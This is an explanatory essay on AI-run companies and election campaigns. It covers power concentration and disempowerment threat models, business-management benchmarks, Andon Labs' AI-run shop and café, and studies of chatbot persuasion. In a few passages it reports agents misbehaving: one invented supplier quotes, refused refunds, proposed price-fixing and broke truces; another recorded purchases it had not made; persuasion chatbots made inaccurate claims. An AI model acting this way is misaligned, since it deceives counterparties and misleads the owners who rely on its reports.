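# Concentration of power through AI-run companies and political campaigns, and whether people can still oppose it

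## What does it mean for AI to run a company or a campaign, and why might that be hard to oppose?

An AI-run organisation is a company or an election campaign in which artificial intelligence makes most of the operating decisions, such as what to charge, whom to hire, which supplier to use, which voters to contact and what to tell them. People at most set the direction and approve a few of the larger choices. Since about 2021, several researchers have argued that if such organisations become normal, economic and political power could become concentrated in a few hands. Most people would then find this hard to oppose, they argue, because strikes, votes, lawsuits and protests would no longer change anything, even though they would still be legal.

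In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the nominees, but they leave more and more of that work to AI systems run by large technology companies. Those systems are biased, and the candidates who get through approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job. Candidates compete over state handouts, the most generous offer wins, and voters go along with it because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy, decides what gets investment and shapes what people believe, including whether they think AI systems deserve rights. Hadshar does not expect anyone in this scenario to take away the vote. She was responding to an interviewer who could not see why people who had fought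 for political rights would ever give them up.

### Rights, leverage and power

The picture depends on the difference between a right and leverage. Leverage is what a person or group can withhold or inflict that the other side cares about, such as work, votes, taxes, purchases or disruption. The right to strike is permission to withhold work, and it gives workers leverage because the employer loses money when the work stops. If the work carries on without them, the right no longer gives them leverage. Voters in Hadshar's America still have leverage because candidates need their votes, but only over matters on which the candidates differ, and the candidates differ on the size of the handout.

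Power is concentrated when a small group, or a few organisations, make the decisions that matter and most people have no effective say. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, defines the most extreme form as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. The present world is a long way from that. By the article's count, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy produces at most a quarter of world output, and every company produces less than 1%. Power can be concentrated even when most people are well off. In Hadshar's example, Americans live comfortably but have no say over foreign policy.

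Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse, even if most people want to reverse it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill finds the word hard to define usefully because it suggests a condition that society can never escape. That leaves out cases where those with power shape society in a certain way and keep doing so. The oligarchs in Hadshar's scenario would be such a case, because they could hand foreign policy back to Congress but nobody else could make them do it.

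### Three degrees of AI management

AI agents would manage the company or campaign. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, browsers, code and bank accounts. The term has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. People can use the same label for software that only calls a tool and software that pursues a long objective alone, so they can infer little about who is in charge of a company from hearing that it "uses AI agents".

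Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer something more useful. They separate what an agent can do from how far its developers let it act without its user. A very capable agent that must consult someone before each action has low autonomy, while an agent with nothing but a calculator can run unattended all day. They grade autonomy by the role that remains for the user:

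- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plans but may have no way to take over directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature.
- An observer can read the activity logs and pull an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

These roles describe one user and one agent on one task. For a whole organisation a coarser scale is enough.

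| Degree | In a company | In a campaign | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | It recommends prices and a manager sets them | It drafts advertisements and staff choose among them | The decisions |
| AI decides with human approval | It sets prices and picks suppliers; a manager signs the large contracts | It chooses messages, audiences and spending; the campaign manager approves the weekly budget | A veto |
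| AI decides while people only own or benefit | It runs the business and shareholders collect dividends | It runs everything and the candidate turns up to speak | Ownership, and perhaps an off-switch |

Operators and collaborators belong in the top row, approvers in the middle row, and observers in the bottom row. Consultants fall somewhere between advice and approval.

The rows describe formal authority, but people can lose real control before they give that authority up. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop an approver from signing without looking. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that needs no approval. People can also lose control by relying on AI advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes politicians who officially make the decisions but look to AI systems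 to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is. Similarly, if a company's board follows every AI recommendation, AI is running the company, regardless of its articles of association.

### The argument in five premises

Nothing in the technology forces an owner to go from taking advice to handing over the business, since developers can build even a very capable agent to ask first. The argument that owners will do it anyway, and that everyone else will then lose their hold over them, has five premises:

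1. AI comes to manage companies and campaigns better and more cheaply than people do.
2. Rivals have to follow, or they lose customers, investors and elections.
3. The gains and the decisions gather in few hands.
4. Companies, and the governments that live on their taxes, stop needing most people's work or consent.
5. The new arrangement protects itself against attempts to undo it.

On this argument, opposition stays legal but has no effect. Opposition generally works by harming the other side's interests or by getting an institution with authority over the other side to act. If companies and governments do not need people's work, a strike does them little harm. If the same companies influence who gets nominated, what voters read and what regulators can find out, legislatures and agencies are unlikely to act. 80,000 Hours expects that once all economic and military activity runs without people,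 strikes and uprisings "won't have any bite".

This argument draws on several writers. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind competitors, until a "production web" of automated firms trades without needing anyone outside it, although no single company or person chose that result. Kulveit and colleagues added that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work and cooperation, and that when one of these systems stops serving people, it can cause the others to stop too. In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described "the intelligence curse", in which a government that lives on income from AI, like one that lives on oil, has less reason to invest in its citizens. Hadshar added that small groups could end up dominant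 by some mixture of seizing power, growing rich and making events harder for everyone else to understand, and she showed how elections could continue even so.

AI-run companies could be hard to oppose even if no small group of people comes out ahead. In Critch's stories, board members, like everyone else, can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Lawsuits against the companies fail because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and the companies' goods are plentiful and cheap. Whether a few people hold the power still matters, because it determines whether opponents have anyone to confront.

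Nominations are probably the weakest part of Hadshar's version. American parties choose most of their nominees in primary elections, in which millions of people vote. Biased software in party offices would have to influence who gets money, staff and attention before voters see any names. That is possible, but it takes more steps than giving a committee a biased shortlist.

### How this differs from a coup or an AI takeover

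In a coup, a small group takes over a government by force or by openly breaching the constitution. AI could make coups easier because plotters would need fewer people to cooperate. Hadshar describes a head of state who gets the government's and military's AI systems trained to be loyal to the head of state personally, and who later cancels the next election while much of the state obeys. The five premises include no such act, and no particular day on which people could see that something had happened and gather against it.

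Writers on AI safety have discussed AI takeover more than any other outcome. In a takeover, AI systems whose goals do not match those of the people they are meant to serve seize control quite suddenly, perhaps after a period of deception. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with their own account, in which neither people nor machines need to scheme and each system can keep doing what its operators ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats concentration of power as a danger that can arise while the technology behaves as its operators intend.

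These outcomes can overlap. Hadshar's nominating software is biased either because somebody arranged it, which is already a quiet seizure of power, or because nobody checked. She expects a mixture of seizures and slower economic change, and says her colleague Tom Davidson gives seizures more weight than she does. People may not be the ones deciding, either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario that looks nearly the same from the outside, where citizens still vote and legislatures still pass budgets, but AI processes now make the real decisions whether or not humans take part.

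### Where each premise can fail

The five premises form a chain, so modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each premise an illustrative 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole chain about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). That assumption matters because much stronger AI would make all five premises more likely at once, so anyone who estimates them in isolation and multiplies will probably get too low a figure. The result also leaves out other ways that extreme power concentration could come about, such as a coup.

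AI might not manage better than people do. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there may be a low limit on how good AI can get at important skills such as persuasion. If so, AI could still make a campaign cheaper to run without winning it many more votes, and rival campaigns would feel little pressure to adopt it.

Even if AI manages companies better than people do, rivals may not have to adopt it. A company with little competition can keep its human managers. A law that requires every firm to have a human decision-maker would not put any firm at a disadvantage against domestic rivals, though it could against foreign ones. Owners may also hold back because they distrust the systems. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of misaligned AI would reduce its use and make would-be usurpers more nervous about relying on it.

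Widespread automation might not concentrate power. If many developers sell models of similar quality, then small firms, unions and ordinary citizens get the same help as large companies. Hadshar grants that there might be no reason to worry about concentration if AI made everyone more capable. But she expects the gains to be unequal, because rich people can buy more computing power and so more AI labour, and because a few developers will probably stay ahead of the rest. Taxes could still spread the money, and she expects governments to try this, but she points out that people who live on handouts have nothing to withhold if the handouts shrink.

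People with great wealth can also still depend on many others. According to Hadshar's article, Amazon takes about 1.5 million people to run, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Whoever directs undertakings of that size has to keep a great many people willing to cooperate. Hadshar argues that AI workforces remove this limit, but they can do so only if they take over nearly all of the work, including physical work. People can also have a say without working. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that unemployed and retired people vote, and that democracies broadly represent them. Hadshar agreed that values count for something but doubted that they would hold, since most of the world does not live in a democracy and AI-made media could change what people believe very fast.

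Norway is an ambiguous test case. It draws about 30% of state revenue from oil, by Hadshar's rough figures, and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money came. Or 30% may be too small a share to undermine democracy, since the Gulf states are nearer 70% and Equatorial Guinea nearer 90%. Norway's example alone can't show which explanation is right. If AI ended up supplying almost all public revenue, we would expect today's democracies to survive under the first explanation but not under the second.

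Finally, even if power concentrates, people could still undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction fail. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues on this point, objecting that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and that every feedback loop they describe makes matters worse. Past technologies met organised resistance, which changed how people used them.

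Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to notice and coordinate, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on policy and public opinion. This is a reason to expect obstacles to resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička shows that accounts of gradual change leave out conflict, but he doesn't show that the opponents of AI would win it, and his own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in. A good deal depends on timing. A strike against automation has its full force only while companies still need the strikers, so people would have to act on what they expect, before most of the harm reaches them. Jedlička thinks they might. He describes a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that could happen because people expect a technological singularity (a threshold in AI development), before anyone reaches it.

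## How much of a company can AI run today?

AI agents can run a vending machine at a profit, but the shop and the café they manage were still losing money in September 2026. In simulations of larger businesses, the best agents sometimes multiply their starting money and sometimes go bankrupt. Large companies use AI for many tasks, but there is little sign that their boards have let it make major decisions. So the first premise of the argument, that AI comes to manage companies better and more cheaply than people do, holds so far only for very simple businesses.

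### A simulated software company

CEO-Bench, a test released in June 2026, puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. According to The Decoder, NovaMind starts with no customers and $1 million in the bank, and the agent is scored on how much cash is left at the end. A full run lasts 500 simulated days, but the company goes bankrupt and the run ends early if the balance ever falls below zero.

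The agent writes and runs computer code. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, adding server capacity, starting research projects and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables, including orders, support tickets and the cash ledger. At the start of each simulated week, the test erases the agent's record of its past actions, so the agent keeps only what it has written in its memory file.

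Much of the important information is hidden from the agent. The market has 26 groups of customers, and the agent can find some of them only by paying for research. It can't directly see what customers will pay, which advertising channel works best for each group, or when a competitor will improve its product. News about the wider economy arrives late.

Mistakes also take time to show. Each simulated customer expects a minimum quality R(p) at price p, and the simulator updates the customer's satisfaction S each day:

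S(today) = λ × S(yesterday) + (1 − λ) × (Q − R(p))

Here Q is the quality that the customer experiences, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old impressions fade. If the agent cuts spending on support, it saves money at once while satisfaction falls gradually. Unhappy customers then file more support tickets and damage the company's reputation, and fewer new customers arrive. When the agent improves the product for everyone, competitors match part of the improvement and customers start to expect more. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy.

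The researchers tested 16 models, with three runs each. These are some of the results from the latest version:

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.76 million | none in the reported run |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
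| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. The best-run figures overstate what a real owner could expect, because they take the best of three runs and an owner gets only one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made $11 million once and went bankrupt around day 190 the other two times.

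Fable 5 did well partly because it kept investing and changing its plans. In its best run, it spent its cash down to about $626,000 by day 30 before the business grew. It put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.6 Sol signed up customers very quickly, then let the business run down until it had no customers left by day 420. That is a reasonable way to maximise cash on day 500, but most owners would want the company to continue after that.

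The rule-based program, which uses no AI, beat every model. It fixes its prices, sells to a single customer group, spends a set amount each day on development and advertising, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers tried 24 versions of its rules on the same simulated market and reported the best. They also had it advertise in the most effective channel, which the AI agents had to discover. The agents clearly missed a simple strategy that would have made them more money, but fixed rules might not beat them in an unfamiliar market.

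The published results include no human players, so we can't tell whether an experienced manager would have done better. The researchers estimate that the most anyone could earn is very roughly $2.2 billion, but this is an accounting estimate, and nobody has found a strategy that comes close. Scores also depend on the software around the model. When the researchers ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside their makers' own coding tools, both took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The simulation also leaves out much of what executives do, including fundraising, security and legal compliance, and reduces the product to a single quality number.

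But the agents are cheap. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in fees for 500 days of management. At that price, an owner might accept a worse manager, but probably not one that bankrupts the company a third of the time.

Unlike CEO-Bench, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent employees to manage. Each of 12 models ran a start-up for a simulated year, starting with $200,000. The agent chose which contracts to accept and whom to assign to them, and each completed job raised the wages of the employees who had done it. About a third of the clients were dishonest and, once the agent had accepted a job, added work until the deadline was nearly impossible to meet. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) each finished with at least $1 million on average, while about half of the models lost money. Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. The agents could see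 only their last 20 turns and their own notes, and in two-thirds of the runs they never wrote down which clients to avoid.

### From a vending machine to a shop and a café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has gone further than most in letting AI run businesses with real money. It began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. The early results were poor. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account, according to the Japanese article *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human score, and newer models have kept raising the record.

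Andon then put a real vending machine in Anthropic's office. The first agent gave products away, turned down good deals and claimed to have a body. By the end of 2025, the best models could run such a machine at a profit, according to technews. Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that another machine using Andon's technology went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI into giving away all its stock.

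In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so their income doesn't depend on Luna's judgment. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and staff schedules, mostly without human input. When its tools break or it is unsure about strategy, Luna asks a human "Board". On the scale set out earlier, this is somewhere between AI that needs approval and AI that runs the business while people own it.

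Luna, an AI store manager, fired one of its workers in August. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Many human managers would have fired the worker sooner, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and acted only after a reminder.

According to Slashdot, the shop was still losing money in September, when a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, found no customers there. Part of the loss comes from the rent, which at $7,500 a month would alone use up Luna's whole budget in just over 13 months. Many human shopkeepers fail on terms like these. Andon hasn't run a similar shop with a human manager, so nobody knows how much of the loss comes from having an AI in charge.

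Andon's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, had a more promising start. When Andon sent Mona the lease, the agent worked out the necessary steps and their order, including food registration and a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It advertised jobs, held interviews and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that the café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days. Mona also sold one customer 300 free-coffee codes for $952 and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it. If the $4,000 includes those two deals, they made up nearly a third of it, and the café can't rely on getting similar deals regularly. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that sales had reached $5,700 by early May, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained.

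Mona was worse at managing the kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Even so, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, which Lichtenberg describes as among the strictest in Europe.

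In September 2026 Andon began opening Pion, the platform behind these businesses, to outsiders as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, a bank account, a web browser and a secure computer, and the user can hand it an existing business or an idea for a new one. Andon wants to see how agents do in many more industries than it could try alone. It also accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring should come first.

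### Fifteen new businesses in three days

The published CEO-Bench results stop at Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Andon Labs has tested newer models on Pion. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages. They had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot and deliver it within 24 hours.

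All 15 lost money. Andon Labs reports that one business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

The test shows that current models can set up a working online business, with payments and customers, without any help. Finding enough customers is harder, and 77 hours is too short to tell whether they would have managed it. I would not read much into the losses, since very few new businesses make a profit in that time and no human founders worked under the same rules. The ranking is not much use either, because an agent that did nothing would have won.

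Buying a business that already has customers avoids this problem. Skyfall AI has put its agent, Steve-001, in charge of three small companies it acquired, with mixed results for revenue. People still approve the major decisions, so it is hard to tell how much of any success or failure is due to the agent.

### What goes wrong

In many of these failures, the agents didn't keep track of things. Luna forgot its own policy, and the agents in YC-Bench kept working for clients who had already cheated them. Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists sent requests to Vendo, another Andon agent, which was responsible for buying supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg writes that Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before. Petersson said that the agent does well with a single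 task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

This is a serious weakness in a manager, because managing is largely handling many things at once over a long time. It may also be one of the easier ones to fix. A good ordering system would have shown Vendo what it had and hadn't bought, as it would for a human buyer. Mona's mistake with the eggs was different. The agent had plenty of general information about cafés but not about what was in this kitchen, which the baristas knew.

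Agents have become harder to cheat. When a Fortune editor gave Vendo a forged letter on hotel stationery, it still refused the request. But an agent that resists fraud can still be dishonest. Claude Opus 5 earned more in Vending-Bench than the other models Andon had tested, and scammers couldn't trick it. According to Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, it also invented quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers, refused to pay refunds, and proposed price-fixing to its rivals after noting that it was illegal. It then broke 11 of the resulting truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In a real market, an owner would be liable for conduct like this, so higher profits in a simulation without regulators and lawsuits may overstate how useful an agent is.

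### Why large companies are different

These results are weak evidence about whether AI could run a company with 50,000 employees. A shop manager can check every shelf, but the head of a large company depends on reports from people who may have their own reasons to slant them. The head must also settle disputes between departments, keep investors and regulators satisfied, and take risks whose results won't be clear for ten years. Running a vending machine or a 500-day simulation doesn't test these skills.

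In other respects a large company might be easier for AI to run. In most of the tests above, AI has to start a business from nothing, which is hard. An established company already has customers, records and procedures. It can divide the work among many agents with narrow jobs, which are the jobs agents do best, and it can afford to have people check them. So I think a large company could automate most of its routine decisions well before any single AI agent could do the chief executive's job.

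Petersson guesses that AI is about two years from being able to run something like Walmart and five from being able to run a health care business, although he sells this technology. He recommends that companies test how much AI can run by building a "shadow copy", in which AI faces the same decisions as the real management and the company compares their choices. This would be better evidence than anything available now, but customers and staff would respond only to what the real company did, so nobody would see the consequences of the AI's choices where they differed from management's.

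### What executives have handed over

Large companies seem to be delegating tasks to AI more than authority. Fortune reported in June 2026, for example, that an AI bot had cut the time the restaurant chain Chipotle takes to hire someone from 12 days to four. In McKinsey's survey *The State of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any single function, such as finance or marketing. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the figures are probably higher now.

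These numbers may understate how willing executives are to defer to AI. In a 2025 survey for the software company SAP, which sells AI to businesses, 44% of 300 senior American executives said they would let AI advice override a decision they had already planned to make, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. It is easy to say this in a survey, and SAP didn't measure how often they had actually done it. But any executives who routinely defer to AI in these ways have already given up some control.

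A few boards have given AI a seat. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC appointed an AI system, Aiden Insight, as a non-voting observer. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI board member with voting rights. These appointments bring publicity, but they give AI little power over decisions, since it has at most one vote among several human directors.

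Executives say a person should stay at the very top. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued on a podcast that people want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO". Gizmodo points out that chief executives have an obvious interest in exempting their own jobs from automation. Petersson also expects top executives to keep their jobs, but with far fewer people under them. A human would then be in charge of a company where AI does nearly everything else.

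### Can an AI be a company director?

In most places an AI cannot legally be a director. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human. Germany requires the same of everyone on a public company's management board. In Britain at least one director must be a natural person. The others can be companies, but not AI systems, because an AI system is not a legal person of any kind.

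Delaware's rules on officers, such as the chief executive, don't state the same requirement. But an AI system can't sign an employment contract in its own right, owe the company a legal duty or pay damages. If a company called its software "chief executive", the law would most likely treat it as a tool that people were using.

These rules govern who holds the office much more than who does the thinking. Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on information from officers, employees and outside experts. It is less clear whether this protection covers advice from software, which is neither an employee nor a person with professional expertise. A director who approved everything without looking could face a lawsuit for neglecting the job. Directors who read the AI's recommendations and ask a few questions are probably safe, even if they agree every time.

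Limited liability companies might let software control a business that has no human owners. In the United States, the owners of these companies, called members, can arrange the management largely as they like through a private contract, the operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could set up such a company, sign an agreement that bound it to do whatever a piece of software decided, and then leave. The company would have no members but could still own property and make contracts, so the software would in effect control a legal person. Many state laws, however, dissolve a company that has had no members for some period, often 90 days. To avoid this, two companies could own each other, so that each always has a member. Courts may well refuse to accept either arrangement, and creditors and banks would have good reason to avoid dealing with such a company.

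In 2021, Wyoming passed a law on decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that run on blockchain software. It originally let a limited liability company register as "algorithmically managed", as long as people could update the software. By contrast, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws stop an AI from being a company in its own right, but they don't obviously prevent it from making a company's decisions. Some writers instead want to create a special legal form for AI-operated entities with their own assets.

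An owner who only wants AI to run a business needs none of this. At Andon Market, Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, and an AI called Luna runs the shop. Requiring human directors would add very little to the cost of such an arrangement and would not return the decisions to humans, but it would give workers, creditors and regulators a person to pursue when something goes wrong.

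## How much of an election campaign can AI run, and does it change votes?

In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used AI to research opponents, draft speeches and fundraising appeals, make advertisements and exchange texts with voters. People still seem to have chosen the strategy. In experiments with paid participants, a conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions more than one with a skilled human does, but few voters reply to campaign chatbots, and most of the effect fades within months. AI conversations therefore probably changed few votes in 2026, although a few votes can decide a very close race.

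### Research, fundraising, targeting and strategy

Political consultants were already using AI for much of their office work before the campaign began. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, an essay from October 2025, cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which most members' firms used AI regularly. Single-purpose products included RivalMind AI, which compiled dossiers on candidates, and DonorAtlas, which gathered data on possible donors. Tech for Campaigns, a group that supports progressive candidates, said AI had cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages in 2024 by a third. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, was using AI to produce hundreds of versions of an ad and to help with targeting, data analysis and strategy. Deseret News (2026) reported that by May 2026 some campaigns were using AI to write whole websites,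 mailings and speeches.

Help with strategy can mean anything from summarising polls to recommending which voters to give up on. No 2026 campaign appears to have said publicly that AI chose its message or divided up its budget without a person's approval. This is weak evidence that none did, because campaigns have reasons to keep quiet. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some clients of companies that sell AI texting would rather not discuss it, partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because they don't know how voters would react.

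The clearest offers to put AI in charge have come from outside serious campaigns. In 2022, a Danish artists' collective had an AI model write the programme of a new party, the Synthetic Party. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make his decisions in office, and lost heavily. AI was the main attraction in both cases, so they are poor evidence of whether it could plan a winning campaign for an ordinary candidate.

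### Advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, counts the political ads that campaigns have made or altered with AI. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 of them in early September 2026. Spending on these ads reached $137 million by mid-October, according to the group's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The week after the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. The true total is almost certainly higher, because researchers can't always tell when an ad contains AI material (Tech Times UK, *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms*, 2026).

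AI-made ads still accounted for less than 2% of spending on campaign ads. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that the tracking firm AdImpact put the total at more than $10 billion in late October. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to run the AI-made ads, so it doesn't show how much of the work AI did or whether a person wrote the script.

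One of the ads, from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, shows his Democratic rival, James Talarico, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis to make God nonbinary. It puts remarks that Talarico really made into an invented scene. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared after 20 seconds. Talarico responded with ads that attacked the fakes, and labelled one of his own ads "Made by humans, not AI". He could respond because Paxton's ad was public, but a candidate has much less chance to answer what a rival's chatbot tells voters in private.

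Nobody has shown that the AI ads won votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on ordinary political ads and found small effects regardless of message, sender or audience. If AI ads are similar, their main benefit to a campaign is that they are quick and cheap to make.

### Text conversations with voters

A person usually writes the first text message, and AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI works from material the campaign has approved, answers within about 30 seconds in any language, and records what the voter cares about, which the campaign can use to shape later messages. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Staff can't check that many replies before they go out. AI acts more independently in these conversations than in any other campaign task, though people write its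 instructions and choose whom to contact.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 is the best-documented example. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced a "virtual assistant" that could answer questions about Taylor's record. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 1%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won by a wide margin, so the chatbot almost certainly didn't decide the race.

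Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1%. It also said that 5–10% of people reply, so most replies must not lead to what the company counts as a conversation. Between 10% and 20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts.

Campaigns have quickly adopted AI texting. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 by July 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used it despite being "personally pretty against AI". Others refused to use it. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which provides texting tools to progressive campaigns, worries that a chatbot will give voters false information, or that people will trick it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

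AI phone calls had gone worse in 2024. Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio, tried a system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024).

### What one conversation can do

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same plan. Researchers measure people's opinions, then randomly assign them either to a chatbot that argues for a position or to a comparison group. They then measure the opinions again, and the difference between the groups is the effect.

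Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in a study of more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, published in *Nature* in 2025. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that supported her. This is roughly four times the average effect of political ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) puts them at 10 points or more for opposition voters in many cases. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions of both candidates.

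A gain in these points doesn't always change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale where 100 means certain support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The chatbots also got some facts wrong even though the researchers had told them to be truthful, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

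In a much larger experiment on what makes a chatbot persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) had 19 AI models talk with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual helped very little. The most persuasive methods worked by getting the models to make more factual claims, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

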